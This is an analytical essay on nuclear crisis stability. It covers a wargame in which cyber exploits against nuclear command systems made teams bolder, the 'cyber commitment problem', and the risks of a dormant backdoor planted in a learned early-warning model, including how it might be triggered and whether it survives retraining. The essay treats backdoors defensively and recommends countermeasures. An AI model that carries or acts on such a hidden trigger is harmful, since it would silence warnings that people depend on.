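Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State". Its neighbour, "Other State", was equally strong and also had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt in a disputed region of Our State, took the region over and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. For each scenario the team wrote a plan, choosing from a list of 16 actions.

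The organisers randomly assigned the teams to four groups, which differed only in what two handouts said. Teams in the first group learned that they had an exploit, a way to attack a weakness in a computer system, against Other State's NC3. It had "a high probability of success" and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second group learned that Other State had the same kind of access to their NC3, and that it was unclear how to fix the problem. The third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

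### What the teams did

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with the exploit did.

| What the organisers told the team | Used the exploit in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| It had an exploit | 82% | 21% |
| It had an exploit and a vulnerability | 92% | 11% |
| It had a vulnerability | Had none | 0% |
| It had neither | Had none | 0% |

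The game gave little support to many theorists' expectation that the vulnerable teams would be the dangerous ones. They had reasoned that a state that fears losing control of its weapons might fire them while it can. In the first scenario, most players who had only a vulnerability said it made them more cautious about nuclear weapons, and one wrote of doubts about whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

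The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a plan for counterforce, which means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. Of these plans, 39 included the cyberattack, and 19 of those combined it with other kinds of attack, such as air strikes. The other four teams did not have the exploit and planned counterforce without a cyberattack.

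Schneider and her co-authors blame overconfidence. The two handouts used nearly the same words and the same caveats, yet players tended to trust their own exploit and to play down the enemy's. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the weakness, although the handout gave them no way to do so. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plan for the second scenario, even though the organisers had told them they had no access to the enemy's system.

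### How far the game applies

The exploit in the game blocked the enemy's launches, and players could use it without firing a nuclear weapon. Many chose it because it seemed less escalatory than the alternatives. By contrast, a backdoor that silences an early-warning system during a real attack benefits its owner only if the owner launches that attack. The 82% and 92% are therefore weak evidence of how many governments would rely on one. The figures for nuclear use are more relevant, and they are much lower. If the four groups were about the same size, the 21% represents roughly six teams.

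The organisers also made the exploit more powerful than they thought realistic, to see whether cyber weapons would matter even in an extreme case. They write that such a capability is unlikely unless the enemy's command system is highly centralised and has few backups. An adviser briefing a real cabinet on an untested backdoor could not honestly promise a high probability of success.

Each team made one move per scenario against an opponent that never replied, so no exploit failed and no team faced the consequences of its move. Many players did think ahead, saving the exploit for later or writing plans in case Other State responded. But a team that expected to see its cyberattack fail might have planned differently.

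No experiment can replace real experience of nuclear war. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, an article on experimental wargames, opens with a remark by Sir Michael Quinlan, a British defence official, that there are no data after 1945 on what would happen after someone used nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* treats this lack of data as a reason to run more wargames, since they at least show how people behave under pressure.

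The differences between the groups are more believable than the percentages. All four groups played the same artificial game, so its artificiality does not easily explain why only those with the exploit used nuclear weapons. The overconfidence is probably the most useful finding for the backdoor argument, because it appeared even in teams without an exploit.

### Why a secret advantage cannot deter

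Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain why secret access could make a crisis more dangerous even if both governments thought clearly. Nuclear weapons deter because a state can show them off. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square, and knowing about them did not help the United States stop them. A cyber weapon, by contrast, usually works only if the victim does not know about it. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the weaknesses it used within weeks of its discovery.

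A state with a backdoor in its rival's warning system cannot use it as a threat, because revealing enough to be believed would let the rival replace the model, and if the state revealed less, the rival could not tell the claim from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

So the two sides enter a crisis with different beliefs about who would prevail. Neither sees a need to back down, because the owner of the backdoor thinks it could strike without suffering full retaliation and the rival thinks its deterrent is intact. The rival might well make concessions if it knew about the backdoor, but only the owner could tell it, and the owner would lose its advantage by doing so.

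What happens next depends on whether the victim finds the fault:

- If the fault stays hidden, Gartzke and Lindsay expect a heightened risk of war.
- If the victim finds it but can't repair it in time, the victim may concede, or may panic and launch while it still can.
- If the victim finds and repairs it, the balance of power returns to normal, but the victim has learned that its rival was preparing to disarm it.

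The last outcome could be worse than a diplomatic quarrel. Wehsener and colleagues report that Russian doctrine treats any attack on Russia's nuclear command network as a possible justification for using nuclear weapons. A dormant backdoor does nothing until a nuclear attack comes, but a government that discovered one during a crisis might respond before confirming that it was dormant.

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. He rates the commitment problem the most dangerous because calmer leaders would not avoid it. He adds that the problem can arise even when the cyberweapon doesn't work, because an attacker's false confidence in its cyberattack has the same effect on the crisis as a real advantage.

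That version fits a dormant backdoor especially well. The defender might retrain the model and remove the backdoor without noticing. The attacker may never learn this, since a working backdoor and a missing one look the same until an attack. It would then keep taking risks based on an advantage it no longer had, against a rival that was right to stand firm. The attacker's beliefs can therefore make a crisis dangerous even if the backdoor is gone.

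### What the attacker cannot know

Lindsay writes that an operation against nuclear command systems needs long reconnaissance, custom engineering for the target, and testing and rehearsal to assure commanders that it will work. Its operators also need feedback on its progress. Someone who planted a dormant backdoor could rehearse on a copy of the model, but only with simulated nuclear attacks.

The planter can learn what an attack looks like only from simulations and test launches, which the defender also relies on. If the two sides' simulations are similar, the defender's tests may trigger the fault. If they differ, the fault may respond to a quirk of the planter's simulator that would not occur in a real attack.

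Even a state that would carry out the attack itself has to predict what the defender will do. Lindsay points out that systems change once a war begins, as parts are damaged and the defender switches to modes of operation it has kept in reserve. A fault planted in peacetime might then have to work in a different version of the system. The defender may also update or retrain the model in peacetime, and the planter cannot count on the fault surviving.

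A simple calculation shows how much these doubts should matter. Suppose a state would gain *G* if its attack went unanswered and lose *C* if the enemy retaliated, and let *r* be the probability that the attack goes unanswered. Attacking is better on average than keeping the peace only if *rG* is greater than (1 − *r*)*C*, which means

*r* > *C* / (*C* + *G*)

If the attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it would gain from success, *r* must be above 99%. By the rule of three, the attacker would need about 300 trials without a failure, under the conditions of real use, to show that *r* is this high, and it has had no such trials.

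*r* is the product of the probabilities of four uncertain steps. The real attack must contain the trigger, the fault must have survived every update, all other sources must fail to raise the alarm, and the strike must destroy the weapons that would have been used to retaliate. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, *r* is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These figures are made up but not unfavorable to the attacker, and they would make relying on the backdoor reckless.

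The calculation changes if the attacker already expects a war. Let *w* be the probability that the enemy will strike anyway and cause the same loss *C*. Doing nothing now has a cost too, and attacking looks better when

*r* > (1 − *w*) × *C* / (*C* + *G*)

With *r* at 41%, that happens once the attacker puts the chance of an enemy strike above about 59%. If overconfidence leads it to think *r* is 80%, a 19% chance is enough. Governments do not decide on nuclear war by comparing averages, and most teams in the game avoided nuclear use even when they believed the enemy might strike first. But the direction of the effect matches how the teams used the exploit. Among those that had both an exploit and a vulnerability, fewer than a quarter used the exploit in the first scenario, while 92% did in the second.

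An untested backdoor is therefore a poor reason to start a war, but a more tempting reason to strike first if war seems unavoidable. Gartzke and Lindsay similarly describe secret access as a hedge for limiting damage if deterrence fails. They cite Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme that East German intelligence reportedly uncovered. Its methods included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack. They doubt that anyone would have planned to do this without also planning to destroy the Soviet weapons, because the disruption would have been temporary.

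Lindsay likewise expects an attacker to want an "insurance policy", such as other ways of destroying the enemy's weapons or a strong deterrent of its own, in case the operation fails. This suggests that other nuclear powers are the most likely to plant a backdoor. It also means a backdoor would probably be part of a larger plan, and the defender might detect the other parts.

Defenders can lower *r* without finding a backdoor by replacing the model from time to time, varying its training data and keeping sensor feeds that bypass it. These precautions give an attacker less reason to expect that no warning will come. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that attackers are most certain of their effects when a network depends on a few large hubs, and that this certainty encourages deliberate escalation. A single model that handled all warning data would be such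 a hub. Most of these precautions, unlike a backdoor, still work once the enemy knows about them, so a government could announce them as part of its deterrent. An overconfident enemy might discount the announcement, as the players discounted the caveats on their handouts.

### What a missed attack would cost

The attacker's gain from silence depends on which weapons the victim would otherwise have launched in time. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United States adopted launch under attack in 1979, when planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. The missiles had to leave within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. Planners set aside at least five minutes for the launch itself, which left 25 for detecting the attack, assessing it, reaching the president and deciding. A fault that delayed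 the warning by ten minutes would use up 40% of that time, and one that suppressed the warning would remove the option of launching under attack.

Consider three imaginary states, and assume that a surprise attack destroys nine out of ten missiles in silos and none on submarines at sea.

| Force | Missiles left to retaliate if leaders launch in time | Missiles left if the system misses the attack |
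|---|---|---|
| 100 in silos | 100 | 10 |
| 100 in silos and 50 at sea | 150 | 60 |
| 50 at sea | 50 | 50 |

The first state loses 90% of its retaliation because one system stays silent, so a backdoor in that system would help an attacker most. Ten missiles still survive, and an attacker has to decide whether it could accept retaliation from ten missiles. For the third state, the warning doesn't change the number of missiles left, but it might give leaders and people in the cities time to reach shelter.

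Surviving submarines also need an order to fire. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and Wehsener and colleagues describe a letter that each one carries, written in advance by the prime minister, telling the commander what to do if an attack has killed the government. This kind of retaliation does not depend on early warning, though the crew has to establish that the attack happened.

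The United States is probably less exposed than the planners of 1979 feared. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike, in addition to the submarines. They conclude that the country should give up launch under attack. They support an alternative called "decide under attack", in which a president who received a warning could order a delayed strike. The strike would go ahead if communications failed, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false.

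They argue that this would also give enemies less reason to use cyberattacks to confuse the warning. That is plausible for an attack that is detected late or ambiguously, but not for one that is missed, because a president who receives no warning would not give the delayed order. The weapons and communications that such a policy requires, which must still work after the warheads land, would help. They reduce what an attacker gains by suppressing the warning, whatever the state's launch policy is.

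Gartzke and Lindsay consider secret access most dangerous in a crisis between a strong nuclear power and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong side can get into the other's command systems and has a realistic hope of destroying a small arsenal. But a state with a small arsenal may not have much of an early-warning system, let alone one with a learned model inside it, so a saboteur may have the fewest opportunities to plant a backdoor in the most vulnerable states.

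### Suspicion without a backdoor

A government might suspect a backdoor that does not exist. Clean tests would not rule one out, because a real backdoor could pass them too. A rival could exploit this by falsely hinting that it had gained access, and Gartzke and Lindsay include such a bluff among their possible outcomes. The bluff would take little effort, but it might work only once, because it would prompt the victim to replace the model.

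Suspicion of such a fault would first reduce leaders' trust in the warning system. An alarm would be as believable as before, since the fault only suppresses alarms, but the absence of an alarm would be less reassuring. In a crisis, a quiet screen normally gives leaders a reason to wait, and one they distrusted might not. Schneider's later article rates cyberattacks that exploit trust in data as the most dangerous for escalation. Here, distrust could do harm even without an attack on the data.

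It is unclear how much crews and leaders trust such systems to begin with. In a tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players had more confidence in human sources than in AI tools and often raised the danger of poisoned data. But the players included AI researchers, and the organisers thought that decision-makers without technical training would probably have behaved very differently. Falcone and colleagues expect operators to trust warning systems too much, because a system that is right nearly every time it reports "no attack" could seem more accurate than it is.

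The wargame shows how states might react if they suspected their command systems were compromised. Many teams that knew of a vulnerability in their system delegated launch authority in advance to lower-ranking commanders or automated the launch decision, partly to convince Other State that disabling their central command would not prevent retaliation. One team authorised its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the command system. The second condition is alarming because an ordinary malfunction can look like sabotage. Under such an order, a fault like the failed chip of June 1980 might have started a war.

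Delegating launch authority can easily create a greater danger than the one it guards against. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a backdoor exists and a 1% chance that a given crisis ends in a real attack. The chance that the backdoor silences the warning in that crisis is then one in 10,000. If the government gives launch authority to ten commanders, each with a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake during the crisis, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 1%, a hundred times higher. These figures are illustrative, but the backdoor can do harm only if the enemy attacks, whereas a mistaken launch can happen in any crisis and would itself start the war.

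Some players suggested a safer response. One wrote that the vulnerability had encouraged both delegation and a move back to analogue command systems. If a warning model is suspected of having a backdoor, the equivalent is to take it out of the chain, or to let crews see the sensor data without it, until engineers have trained a replacement. Warnings might be slower or less accurate for a while, but the government would still decide for itself whether to launch, and a rival relying on the backdoor would have to start again.
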